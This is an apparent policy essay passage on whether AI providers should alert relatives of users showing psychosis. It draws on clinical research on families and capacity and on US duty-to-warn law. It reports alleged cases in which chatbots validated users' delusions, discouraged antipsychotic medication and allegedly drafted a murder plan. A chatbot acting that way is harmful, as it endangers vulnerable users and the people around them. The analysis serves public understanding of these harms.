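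Companies have released newer models since these tests, and chatbots can evidently reply well to delusions. But none of the tests measured whether deluded people contact anyone after getting a good reply. The case for leaving relatives out depends heavily on users taking the chatbot's advice to seek help, and the hotline referrals that Google describes did not save Jonathan Gavalas.

### Whether someone with a delusion can still decide

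Autonomy is worth respecting because people can understand a choice and weigh it against what they care about. Psychosis can take that ability away. If Google kept quiet in Gavalas's last days out of respect for his wishes, those were wishes he probably would not have had if he were well. Someone who values his freedom might therefore want his father to know, because death or two months in hospital takes away far more freedom than a father's visit.

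A person can lose the capacity to make one decision and still be able to make others. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time if an impairment of the mind leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. A diagnosis, or a delusion about something unrelated to the decision, isn't enough to show that they lack capacity.

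A person with delusions can still be competent to make a grave medical decision, as the 1993 English case *Re C* shows. C was a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had paranoid schizophrenia and believed that he had had a great international career as a doctor. When his foot became gangrenous, a surgeon gave him a 15% chance of survival without amputation below the knee. C refused the amputation, and less drastic treatment averted the immediate danger. The judge then found that C understood the risk and could weigh it despite his delusions, and barred the hospital from amputating without his consent.

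C's case may not be typical. Owen and colleagues (2008) assessed people newly admitted to a London psychiatric hospital and estimated that 60% lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment. In a later study, the same group found that poor insight was the best indicator of incapacity among patients with psychosis or mania. Loss of insight is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that someone can't make decisions about treatment. But inpatients are more ill than most users a chatbot company would worry about, and deciding whether a mother may be told is simpler than deciding whether to take an antipsychotic.

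On the day Irwin told ChatGPT that talking to his mother had grounded him, he could probably have answered the simpler question of whether she should know how he was. His belief that he had discovered faster-than-light travel had little to do with that question. Gavalas's delusion was partly about his father, so it would have distorted his decision about whether his father should know. The argument from capacity is therefore a much stronger reason to respect Irwin's refusal than Gavalas's.

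Its supporters can still say that Google could not have told the two men apart. A clinician tests capacity by explaining the choice and listening to the answer, whereas a provider would usually be guessing from messages about something else. But a chatbot could at least ask, "Would you mind if your father knew about this?", and the reply would reveal a good deal. If it showed that the user thought his father was a spy, the company would know that his refusal was unreliable, and on this view it would still do nothing with that knowledge.

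Most people would make an exception when someone is about to die, and let the company call the emergency services. They then have to justify a rule under which Google could have sent armed police to a frightened man with knives, who thought federal agents were watching him, but could not have called his father, Joel Gavalas. One justification is that the police have legal powers and answer to the courts for how they use them, while a father has neither training nor oversight. That is a fair reason to distrust relatives in general, though it probably would not have satisfied Gavalas.

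## Do relatives help when someone is becoming psychotic?

Joel Gavalas had no psychiatric training, but any psychiatrist assessing his son would have wanted to talk to him. When clinicians suspect psychosis, they routinely seek information from people who know the patient, which they call collateral information. Researchers have studied how families affect psychotic illnesses since the 1950s. Nearly all of that research concerns relatives who were in touch with a clinician, so it is better evidence of what relatives can do than of what they would do after a short message from a chatbot company.

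### What psychiatrists ask relatives

A psychiatrist usually begins by asking what the person is normally like. A man who talks for an hour about the end of the world may have done so since his teens, or he may have talked mostly about football until last month, and his sister can tell the psychiatrist which. The psychiatrist then asks about timing. If he needed less and less sleep but had more energy than usual before the strange ideas began, he may be manic. If he took a lot of drugs the weekend before, the drugs may explain the episode. To judge the danger, the psychiatrist also asks whether he has talked of dying, threatened anyone or stopped eating.

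Relatives' accounts are especially valuable when the patient has lost insight, because he may leave out whatever he doesn't regard as a symptom. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties who went to an emergency department with his partner and a friend after sleeping about five hours in six nights. He believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and what little insight he had was mainly about his insomnia. His partner described long, intense conversations with ChatGPT that seemed to build up his beliefs. The transcript he gave the doctors confirmed this and also showed ChatGPT discouraging him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic they had prescribed.

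The American Psychiatric Association's 2020 guideline on schizophrenia describes relatives and friends as valuable sources of information about a patient's history and current behaviour. Clinicians normally ask the patient's permission before contacting relatives or friends. If the patient refuses, the guideline still lets a clinician listen to a relative who gets in touch, provided the clinician discloses nothing confidential. For cases involving chatbots, *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to involve families in safety planning and teach them warning signs such as withdrawal and changes in mood.

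Practice often falls short of this advice. *Next of kin involvement in mental health care services* (Prien, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of relatives in 22 countries, in which more than 40% were dissatisfied with their part in treatment and their influence on important decisions.

### When the patient and a relative disagree

If a mother says that her son threatened her, and he says that she wants him out of the house, clinicians don't automatically believe either of them. They generally trust descriptions of events more than interpretations, so they give more weight to "he taped foil over the windows on Tuesday" than to "he's paranoid". They ask how the relative knows, consider what each person stands to gain, and look for a third source, such as an employer or a friend. They can also see the patient again a few days later.

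Relatives can be wrong, and sometimes they have a motive to be. In 1972 Martha Mitchell, whose husband had been President Nixon's attorney general, told reporters about wrongdoing in Nixon's re-election campaign. She also said that a guard had held her in a hotel room and that she had been forcibly sedated there. Nixon's circle portrayed her as an unstable drinker, but much of her story turned out to be true. Psychologists now call it the "Martha Mitchell effect" when a clinician mistakes a true but improbable story for a delusion.

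A chatbot provider with a mother's report and her son's chats would have no other source of information and could not watch him answer questions.

### The 19-year-old and "Noah"

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media carried coded messages guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. A first-episode psychosis programme prescribed paliperidone, an antipsychotic, and his parents supported him as the dose rose. Six weeks later he had improved only a little.

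His parents told the team that he had become more secretive and avoidant. He was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His illness could have been getting worse, but a 19-year-old whose parents help with his medication might also just want some privacy.

The explanation came through a peer-support worker, a staff member who typically has personal experience of mental illness. The young man got on well with the worker, who learned that he talked with the chatbot for several hours a day. He called it "Noah" and described it as "the only person that understands me". When he raised worries about paliperidone, the chatbot had repeatedly endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas mention no transcript, so the team apparently relied on the young man's own account of the chatbot's replies.

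If his account was accurate, the chat record contained the advice to skip doses before anyone at the clinic knew about it. But a reviewer at the chatbot company could easily have missed its importance. Many people complain to chatbots about their medicines, and the company may not have known that this user was being treated for psychosis, or that his doctors were puzzled by his slow progress. His parents knew about the diagnosis and the prescription but apparently not about the advice. With all of this information, the team could see that the drug might have done little because he wasn't taking it consistently.

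After he and his parents agreed, the team switched him to a long-acting injection. They told him they were worried that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but didn't argue about whether Noah was right. He helped write a plan to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only briefly, with supervision. Over about three months, he became less convinced of his delusions and began to say that the chatbot had misled him.

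The case gives some support to inward reports. If his parents had told the company he was in treatment for psychosis, a reviewer would have had reason to take a complaint about tablets seriously. An outward alert would have helped mainly if it had mentioned medication, because his parents already knew something was wrong. The case also gives some support to leaving relatives out, since he confided in a member of staff rather than his parents. If an alert had led them to confront him about Noah, he might have confided in nobody.

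The case is weak evidence for any of these conclusions. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call it a "vignette" and acknowledge that other factors, such as poor insight, may have contributed to the treatment failure. The same plan included the injections, the limits on the chatbot and a support group for social anxiety, so nobody can tell which helped most.

### Who starts the search for help

In a first episode, someone other than the patient often notices the problem. In *Pathways to Care*, a study of people with psychosis in Karachi, relatives were the first to notice a change in almost half of cases. *Pathways to psychiatric care in Debre Berhan, Ethiopia* found that relatives had prompted the search for care in most cases among psychiatric patients of all kinds. But the relatives didn't necessarily know where to go. About 63% of the Ethiopian patients went to a religious healer first, and only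 19% went straight to the psychiatric service.

A long delay before treatment tends to go with a worse outcome, so it matters whether relatives shorten it. Morgan and colleagues (2006) studied nearly 500 people with a first episode of psychosis in London and Nottingham. Those whose families were involved in seeking help had gone untreated for less time, even after the researchers adjusted for how suddenly the illness began. But these families may have differed from the others in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that their involvement shortened the delay.

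In the late 1990s, under a scheme called TIPS, health services in the Norwegian county of Rogaland advertised the signs of psychosis to the public and set up teams that anyone could ring, including worried relatives. The teams assessed people quickly. Melle and colleagues (2004) found that the median time from the onset of psychosis to treatment was 5 weeks there, compared with 16 weeks in parts of Norway and Denmark without the scheme. After the advertising stopped, the median in Rogaland rose to about 15 weeks, even though the teams continued (Joa and colleagues, 2008).

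The scheme's results don't show how much families contributed, because teachers and family doctors saw the advertisements too. But the scheme gave a mother worried about her son a clinician who would see him. An alert from an AI provider might worry her just as much without giving her anyone to ring. The provider could partly fix this by including the number of the nearest early-psychosis service, where one exists.

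Relatives can also get a deluded person to hospital without changing his mind. The man who had slept five hours in six nights later wrote that he had started "ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors", yet he went to the emergency department with his partner and friend. Jacob Irwin and the Danish student also went into hospital voluntarily after their families stepped in, though their families had not talked them out of their beliefs.

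### How early relatives notice a relapse

Relatives who have seen one episode know better what to look for. *Relapse in schizophrenia* (1980) reports interviews with 145 patients and 80 family members, most of whom were aware of early signs such as poor sleep, poor concentration, loss of appetite and low mood. According to *The nature of relapse in schizophrenia* (Emsley, Chiliza and colleagues, 2013), 68% of the relatives in that study said the first noticeable signs appeared a week or more before the relapse, compared with about half of the patients. In a later study by Birchwood and colleagues, 75% of relatives had noticed changes two to four weeks before relapse. In Emsley's research, caregivers estimated the gap at 16 days on average.

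Such estimates may be too high, because people often give them after the relapse. A father whose daughter relapsed in May will remember her bad nights in April, but he may have forgotten the bad nights last autumn that weren't followed by a relapse. *Prospective study of prodromal symptoms in schizophrenic relapse* (1985) offers some reassurance, since it found that clinicians using reports from patients and families could identify early signs as they occurred.

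Even so, early signs predict relapse only moderately well. *Developing a Hypothetical Implementation Framework of Expectations for Monitoring Early Signs* cites a review in which early signs predicted a median of 61% of relapses and correctly ruled out relapse in a median of 81% of cases where none followed. The results varied a lot, and in one study the signs predicted only 10% of relapses. Some relapses also come on too fast for anyone to act. In the 1980 interviews, 11% of relatives put the warning period at less than a day.

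A first episode usually develops more slowly than a relapse, over months or years, but relatives have no earlier episode to compare it with. *Perception of risk of relapse among patients* reports that families were confused and overwhelmed at first and recognised the warning signs more quickly after a relapse. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in a first episode, so many of their relatives were probably still confused. Joel Gavalas, for example, merely found his son's remarks about AI odd. An alert to someone like him would need to explain what such remarks might mean.

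### What family programmes achieve

In a typical family programme, a clinician meets the relatives over several months, often with the patient present. The clinician explains the illness and helps them solve problems at home and plan for a crisis. *Understanding long-acting injectables in the context of treatment planning for schizophrenia* cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 874 patients. In it, 28% relapsed with a family programme, compared with 49% with usual care, which is about one fewer relapse for every five patients.

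A larger comparison covered 90 randomised trials with 10,340 participants, most of whom had schizophrenia. Nearly every type of programme cut the odds of relapse over 12 months, by between 37% and 82%. Teaching families about the illness, without training them in particular skills, worked best. But programmes designed for a crisis and teaching that lasted two sessions or fewer had no clear effect.

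An outward alert is very brief and arrives in a crisis, so it resembles those two types more than the programmes that worked. That makes it hard to cite the success of family programmes as evidence that a two-line message would prevent relapse. The comparison doesn't prove that brief contact is useless, though, and it left out trials in which every patient was acutely ill.

*Family therapy for persons with schizophrenia* reports larger effects from longer treatment. An older review, *A systematic review of the international published literature relating to quality*, found that programmes for patients and relatives together worked better than programmes for relatives alone. It also cites advice that the best time to engage a family is during the acute phase or a crisis. This advice gives some support for alerting relatives, provided that someone then works with the family.

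Official guidelines recommend similar help. In 2014, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) told psychosis services to offer a family programme to every family that lives with the patient or is in close contact. The programme should run for at least ten sessions over three months to a year and include the patient if practical. The American guideline of 2020 only "suggests" such programmes, which is its weaker grade of recommendation.

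The evidence is less settled for people early in their illness. Claxton, Onwumere and Fornells-Ambrojo (2017), in *Do Family Interventions Improve Outcomes in Early Psychosis?*, noted that results for this group had been inconsistent. A meta-analysis by Camacho-Gomez and Castellvi (2020) pooled 11 randomised trials with 1,360 people and concluded that family programmes reduce relapse, symptoms and time in hospital. *A systematic review of specialized psychosocial and complex psychosocial interventions* describes this meta-analysis as covering first-episode patients.

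Prien and colleagues looked at 50 reviews of relatives' involvement in mental health care. Overall, the reviews reported benefits for both patients and relatives, but their quality was very poor and the certainty of the evidence was low. One review found no effect on relapse or readmission, though Prien and colleagues criticise it for contradicting itself.

### When home makes things worse

In the 1950s, psychiatrists in London investigated whether patients who left hospital to live with parents or spouses stayed well for longer. According to *Measuring emotions*, a history of this research, these patients relapsed more often than those who lived independently.

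To find out why, researchers began to measure something called expressed emotion. An interviewer asks a relative about the patient and rates the answers. According to *Differential correlates of criticism versus emotional overinvolvement towards patients with schizophrenia*, a high rating reflects criticism, hostility or emotional over-involvement, which includes being intrusive, overprotective or self-sacrificing. A devoted mother who never leaves her son alone can therefore get the same high rating as a father who calls him lazy.

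Ma, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The predictive power of expressed emotion and its components in relapse*, pooled 30 studies that followed patients with schizophrenia over time. About half of the families were rated high in expressed emotion, and patients in those families had 3.7 times the odds of relapse. Relapse was common, at about 44% overall, so those odds correspond to very roughly 59% of patients relapsing in high-rated families and 28% in the others, or about twice the risk. NeuRA's *Technical commentary family relationships* (2017) summarises another meta-analysis, of 34 studies with 1,982 patients, which found nearly the same relative risk, 1.95.

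Some of this difference may arise because more severely ill patients put more strain on their families. About three-quarters of the studies in the review by Ma and colleagues didn't clearly report whether they had accounted for other differences between patients. Family warmth was associated with fewer relapses, but that result comes from just two studies with 116 patients.

The findings may also apply less to mania, which many of the chatbot cases resemble. *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder* describes a study that linked high expressed emotion to new episodes of depression but not of mania.

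A provider that sends an alert without the user's consent will usually not know what kind of household will receive it. A father who already thinks his son is wasting his life might respond to an alert that his son "may be losing touch with reality" by taking away his laptop. Family programmes have good results on average, but the clinicians who run them work directly on this kind of reaction, so those results don't show what an alert would do in the same home. A contact the user has chosen is probably more likely to be warm, although nobody has tested this for chatbot alerts.

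Some patients have stronger reasons to exclude a relative. Varese and colleagues (2012) found that people with psychosis had nearly three times the odds of having suffered childhood adversity, which includes abuse, neglect, bullying and the death of a parent. A woman whose father abused her may refuse to let anyone contact him. A provider that mistook her refusal for paranoia could put her back in touch with him.

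The American guideline recommends discussing why a patient doesn't want someone involved. The patient may not want to be a burden, may have felt unsupported in the past, or may have a delusion about that person. Patients can usually name someone else they trust. A chatbot could ask users about this too, and the provider would often learn of a better person to alert.

### Text messages to relatives

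A trial in rural Hunan, China, is the closest researchers have come to testing automated messages to relatives. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Lay health supporters aided by mobile text messaging to improve adherence*, randomly assigned 278 villagers with schizophrenia to a free-medicine programme, either alone or combined with text messages and a lay supporter, who was a relative or a community volunteer.

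Patients and supporters received two texts a day, one about schizophrenia and one with a reminder to take medicine. They also occasionally received a checklist of 14 signs of relapse and side effects. If any applied, the supporter texted back "1" and a coordinator phoned. When there were signs of relapse, a village doctor assessed how serious they were and the coordinator arranged an appointment with a psychiatrist. Over six months, 22% of the text-message group relapsed, compared with 34% of the others, and 7% went back into hospital, compared with 21%.

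These are large differences, but the programme differed greatly from a chatbot alert. The patients were 46 years old on average and had been ill for 18 years. The supporters had agreed to the role and received training, and they raised the alarm themselves. This made the programme closer to an inward report, except that the report went to a health service. *Digital mental health in China* adds that the research didn't examine how much the supporters contributed, so the texts may account for less of the effect than the results suggest.

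A Czech programme called ITAREPS also collects reports from relatives. *The Information Technology Aided Relapse Prevention Programme in Schizophrenia* explains that every week the patient and a family member each answer ten questions about warning signs by text message. If a score is too high, the system emails the psychiatrist, who is meant to raise the dose of antipsychotic by 20% within 24 hours. *Psychosocial Interventions in the Rehabilitation and the Management of Psychosis and Schizophrenia* reports that hospital admissions fell by 60% in an early study of 45 patients and 39 relatives. The study compared the same patients before and after they joined, with no control group, and people often join such a programme after a bad spell that would have passed anyway. *Early Signs Monitoring to Prevent Relapse in Psychosis and Promote Well-Being* reports that in later work, patients and relatives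 used the system inconsistently and adherence to the treatment protocol was low.

*The ILIA study* (Hiller, Emde and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a newer app with 110 outpatients in Germany. When a patient's answers suggest a coming relapse, the app alerts the patient and the clinician, but not relatives. The patient and clinician then decide together what to do.

### A trial of alerts to relatives

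Researchers do not appear to have run a trial to see what happens after relatives receive a short automated message that someone may be losing touch with reality. An AI provider and a team of psychiatrists could run one together. They would invite adult users to name a contact while they are well, and ask both the user and the contact to consent.

If trained reviewers later judged that a user might be losing touch with reality, a computer would randomly choose one of three responses. In the first, the chatbot would reply more safely and suggest professional help. In the second, it would do the same, and the provider would also send the contact a short alert. In the third, the contact would receive the alert and then a call from a clinician, who would ask what they had noticed and arrange an assessment if necessary. The results would show whether an alert helps on its own or only when a clinician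 follows it up.

The researchers would measure how soon a clinician saw the user, how long any psychosis went untreated, and how many users harmed themselves or were hospitalized against their will. They would also need to interview users and contacts separately about arguments, violence and loss of trust. The study would need to include users who turned out not to be ill, because a false alert could harm them too.

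Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose 30% of users would otherwise go into hospital and an alert reduced this to 20%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference would take about 290 users in each of the three groups. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimates, finding those 870 people in one week would require more than 1.2 million participants. Recruiting over a year would require fewer participants, but probably still more than anyone except a large provider could enrol.

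Early-psychosis clinics could run a smaller trial among people who have recovered from a first episode. Relapse is common in this group, and their clinicians could check whether each alert was right. But the results wouldn't show how alerts work for someone like the Danish student, whose family had never seen him psychotic.

Neither trial would directly test alerts sent without consent, because all participants would have agreed beforehand. Reports from relatives to the provider would be easier to study. A provider could randomly assign these reports to either prompt review by clinically trained staff or its ordinary handling. A month later, researchers could ask the relatives how the person was doing, without telling them anything about the account.

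## Is a provider legally bound to warn relatives?

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled that an AI provider must tell relatives when an adult user is losing touch with reality, and no American statute appears to require it. The usual comparison is with psychotherapists, many of whom have a legal duty to act, known as a duty to warn or protect, when a patient threatens to kill someone. This duty exists to protect the people the patient might attack, so relatives benefit from it only if they are in danger themselves or can reach the person who is.

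### The Tarasoff case

In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police that he thought Poddar had paranoid schizophrenia and asked them to detain him. The officers questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go once he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The psychologist's superior then decided against further attempts to confine him. Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents about the threat, and in October Poddar killed her.

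Tatiana's parents sued, and in 1974 California's Supreme Court ruled that the therapists had owed her a warning. The court reheard the case and in 1976 replaced the duty to warn with a wider duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, a therapist might have to warn the victim or "others likely to apprise the victim of the danger", call the police, or take some other step. The ruling gave the victim's relatives a part, since Tatiana's parents could have passed on a warning, but the court did not suggest that the therapists should have told Poddar's own parents about his state of mind. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless.

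A therapist has this duty only under three conditions. First, there must be a special relationship. American law doesn't normally require anyone to protect one person from another, but it makes an exception for someone with a particular responsibility for one of them, as a therapist has for a patient. Second, the patient must pose a serious danger of violence, which the therapist recognised or should have recognised by the standards of the profession. Third, the therapist must be able to identify the likely victim.

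California's Supreme Court applied the last condition strictly in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). The county had released a boy into his mother's custody although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a neighbour's son. The child's parents argued that the county should have warned somebody, but the court held that it had no duty to warn them, the police, other local parents or the boy's mother, because he had threatened no particular child. Since the county did not have to warn even the mother, it is hard to read *Tarasoff* as giving families a general right to know.

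The rules differ between states. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit them to, and four that have recognised no such duty in any form. In California, a therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened victim and the police. Washington State's Supreme Court went further in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), after a psychiatric outpatient killed his former fiancée and her son. It held that a psychiatrist may have to protect foreseeable victims even if the patient never named them. Edwards's study linked mandatory duties to more homicides.

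### Parents who were not told about a suicide risk

Tammy Bellah died of an overdose in 1973 while under the care of a psychiatrist, Daniel Greenson. He had written in his notes that she was disposed to suicide but had not told her parents, who sued him. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend the duty to warn from *Tarasoff* to patients who endanger only themselves. The court accepted that a psychiatrist must take reasonable care to prevent a patient's suicide, but held that this care need not include telling the family. If a psychiatrist need not tell parents that their adult daughter may kill herself, a software company probably need not tell them that she thinks she is a prophet.

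Courts have required more of schools. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court considered the death of Nicole Eisel, a 13-year-old who had told friends she planned to kill herself. The friends told a school counsellor, who told Nicole's own counsellor. Both questioned Nicole, and when she denied it, they did not contact her parents. She died soon afterwards in a murder-suicide pact with another girl. The court held that school counsellors who know of a pupil's suicidal intent must use reasonable means to prevent the suicide, and calling her father could have been one of them. But schools stand in for parents during the day, and a 13-year-old's parents are already responsible for her care. The ruling therefore offers some support for alerting the parents of children who use chatbots, but very little for alerting the parents of adults.

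*Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018) is more useful because it concerned an adult. Han Nguyen, a doctoral student, killed himself on campus in 2009. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a university has a limited duty to act if it actually knows that a student has stated a plan to commit suicide, or has attempted it while enrolled or shortly before enrolling. To meet this duty, staff should follow the university's suicide prevention protocol. If it has none, they should alert officials who can help the student get clinical care, and notify the student's emergency contact if the student refuses it.

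The Massachusetts court required universities, in some cases, to contact someone close to a student, even if the student objected. No other American ruling has required something so similar to alerting a trusted contact. But MIT won, because Nguyen's known suicide attempts had happened more than a year before he enrolled and he had never told its staff that he planned another. Knowing that a student held strange beliefs would not have created a duty either, since knowing about past suicide attempts did not.

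### Counsellors who aren't therapists

An AI provider is not a therapist, even if some users treat its chatbot as one. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is the leading California case on people who give emotional support without a professional licence. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old, had talked about his troubles with pastors at his church. After he took an overdose in March 1979, two of them visited him in hospital, and he told each he was sorry he had survived. They assumed the staff already knew and told nobody, and Nally killed himself a few weeks later.

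Nally's parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist, but California's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no general duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help. It had found such duties mainly in hospitals, which control a patient's surroundings, and the pastors had no such control over Nally. OpenAI could similarly argue that it doesn't control the surroundings of someone using ChatGPT at home. The families' lawyers could reply that the pastors had only talked with Nally, whereas OpenAI designs what its chatbot says, stores the conversation and can end it.

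### When a relative is the one who reports

All these families complained that nobody had told them about a danger. In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the information came from a relative. A man told his father that he was thinking of harming Keith Ewing, his former girlfriend's new boyfriend. The father told his son's therapist, David Goldstein, who urged him to take his son to hospital. The son went in voluntarily, left the next day, and killed Ewing and himself the day after.

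Goldstein argued that he had no duty to warn Ewing because his patient had never made the threat to him directly. A California appeals court disagreed, holding that a family member's message to a therapist can count as a communication from the patient if it is meant to help with the treatment. So a father's report can create a duty to warn someone else, but not a duty to tell the father anything.

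The ruling applies to psychotherapists. If courts ever held AI providers to a similar standard, a company that received reports from relatives could be said to know more about its users' condition, which would increase its risk of being sued for doing nothing. Its lawyers might therefore advise against opening a reporting channel. Legislators who want providers to listen to families could reduce this risk by protecting companies that review reports promptly and in good faith.

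### A psychotic student at UCLA

Few of the leading cases involve a person whom an institution knew to be psychotic, but *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018) does. A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, heard voices and believed that other students were insulting him. The university knew about his symptoms and tried to get him treatment. In 2009 he stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory.

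California's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect their students from foreseeable violence during classes and similar activities, so UCLA owed Rosen that duty. The court did not say that UCLA had to tell her attacker's family about his illness, and Rosen's claim depended on the risk of violence.

### Whether the conditions fit an AI provider

The argument for a special relationship is strongest when a company's staff have read a user's conversations, because they then know something alarming about a particular person and can restrict the account. The argument is much weaker for the hundreds of millions of people whose messages only software has scanned. A therapist chooses patients, sees them regularly and is trained to assess them, while a company may know a user only by an email address.

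The families can make a claim that doesn't depend on this condition. A person who has helped create a danger owes ordinary care to those it threatens, even without a special relationship, a rule California's Supreme Court restated in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). If ChatGPT made a user's delusions worse and he harmed someone, the victim's family can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. This argument is similar to the comparison with a hiking guide and has the same weakness, because a jury could decide that OpenAI should have closed the account without deciding that it should have warned a relative.

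Most delusions don't meet the condition of serious danger. The woman who is sure that ChatGPT loves her threatens nobody, and neither did the Danish student when he wrote to politicians about tariffs. Jacob Irwin's case involved serious harm, but mainly to him, and *Bellah* weighs against a duty to tell his mother even if OpenAI had foreseen that harm. There is also no professional standard for judging what a reviewer should have noticed, because reviewing chatbot conversations is such a new job.

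The requirement that a victim be identifiable is sometimes the easiest to meet. If a man writes that his mother is poisoning him, he can mean only one person, though the company would still have to find her name and telephone number. A threat against "everyone at school" is less likely to meet the requirement, and under *Thompson* it might create no duty to warn.

### Lior's case for a narrow duty

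Lior thinks courts should adapt *Tarasoff* to AI companies anyway. She reads its reasoning as being that someone with special knowledge of a danger, and a particular responsibility for the person who poses it, should act. She thinks this could extend to a company whose systems have flagged a user. She also points out that a therapist has to break a professional confidence to give a warning, while AI companies owe their users much weaker confidentiality. The duty would therefore conflict less with a company's other obligations than with a therapist's.

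A duty of this kind would help the people suing in a practical way. Many current suits treat a chatbot as a defective product, but lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a product and how to prove a defect in a system so hard to inspect. Under Lior's approach, a court would decide whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew, which is a more familiar question. The answer would depend on flags, reviews and staff decisions, which leave records.

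Lior wants the duty to cover, at first, only conversations that a company's systems already flag as potentially dangerous. A broader duty might encourage mass surveillance. It might also tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they could say they knew nothing, though she expects courts to reject that excuse. She regards Tumbler Ridge as a relatively straightforward case because staff had reviewed the flagged conversations. She thinks the 38 flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account could support a claim that Google should have restricted the account or alerted the authorities.

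Her point about confidentiality shows only that a duty to warn would burden companies less than it burdens therapists. It doesn't show that companies have the responsibility for users that *Tarasoff* also requires, and *Nally* suggests that emotional conversations alone don't create it. Her argument is stronger for violence than for suicide, where she acknowledges that courts have sometimes refused to extend the duty. Her proposal applies only when danger is foreseeable, so it would not require a company to tell a user's sister about a harmless delusion.

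### Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother

The killing of Suzanne Adams in August 2025 is the case that most closely fits a duty to warn a relative. The user, Soelberg, had lost touch with reality, and Adams was both the relative who might have been warned and the victim. Collins and colleagues report that, according to police, Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, beat and strangled her at the home they shared in Greenwich and then killed himself.

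Two estates have sued OpenAI over the deaths, and their accounts of the conversations are still allegations. Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, describes a decline that began in 2018 with a divorce, heavy drinking and suicidal behaviour. He later spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* adds the allegation that ChatGPT told him his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

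If that is accurate, OpenAI could have identified the person at risk, and there is a strong claim that its product helped create the danger. However, the public chats contain no discussion of Soelberg killing his mother, and her estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. California's statute makes a therapist liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence. On the public evidence, even a California therapist who had heard everything Soelberg typed might not have had to warn her. A clinician might still have been very worried, because a man who believes that the woman he lives with is trying to murder him may decide to defend himself.

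In *Thapar v. Zezulka* (1999), a similar but older case from Texas, a psychiatrist's patient had delusions about his stepfather. He told her he felt like killing his stepfather but had decided not to. She admitted him to hospital, and he went home a week later. Within a month he shot his stepfather dead. The psychiatrist had warned neither the family nor the police. The Texas Supreme Court held that she had no duty to warn them, partly because state law allowed her to disclose such a threat only to medical or law enforcement personnel. A relative in plain danger from a delusional patient can therefore have no right to a warning in Texas but a strong claim to one in another state.

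Neither Soelberg suit has produced a ruling on this point. First County Bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued in a California state court in December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports, citing the complaint, that this was the first case against an AI company to allege harm to a third party. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that case because the state suit covered the same events. He refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one, since whether ChatGPT helped cause Adams's death is a different question from whether it helped cause her son's suicide. His decision let both suits continue but made no finding about what OpenAI knew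 or what legal duties it had.

Both estates accuse OpenAI of "failure to warn", which in product liability law usually means that a manufacturer did not tell people about a hazard of its product, as when a drug company leaves a side effect off the label. OpenAI could fix that failure by notifying every user that long conversations may reinforce delusions. A *Tarasoff* warning is about a particular person and goes to someone that person may hurt. The estates could win by showing that OpenAI should have warned users about its product, without establishing that it should have contacted Adams.

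The state suit has joined a group of California cases against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court began coordinating twelve of them in February 2026, and that the alleged harms include reinforced delusions as well as suicide. One of the plaintiffs is Allan Brooks, who wrote to OpenAI about his delusional episode. These cases could eventually decide what a provider owes someone who becomes deluded while using its product, though that would be a duty to the user rather than to relatives.

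A suit reported in November 2026 may more directly test whether an AI company owes a relative a duty under *Tarasoff*. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, it alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. A request for such a plan would be much clearer evidence of danger than anything made public about Soelberg, and it would identify the husband as the target. The suit would be less useful for deciding how to respond to delusions in general, since anyone planning a murder is dangerous, deluded or not.

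### Tumbler Ridge

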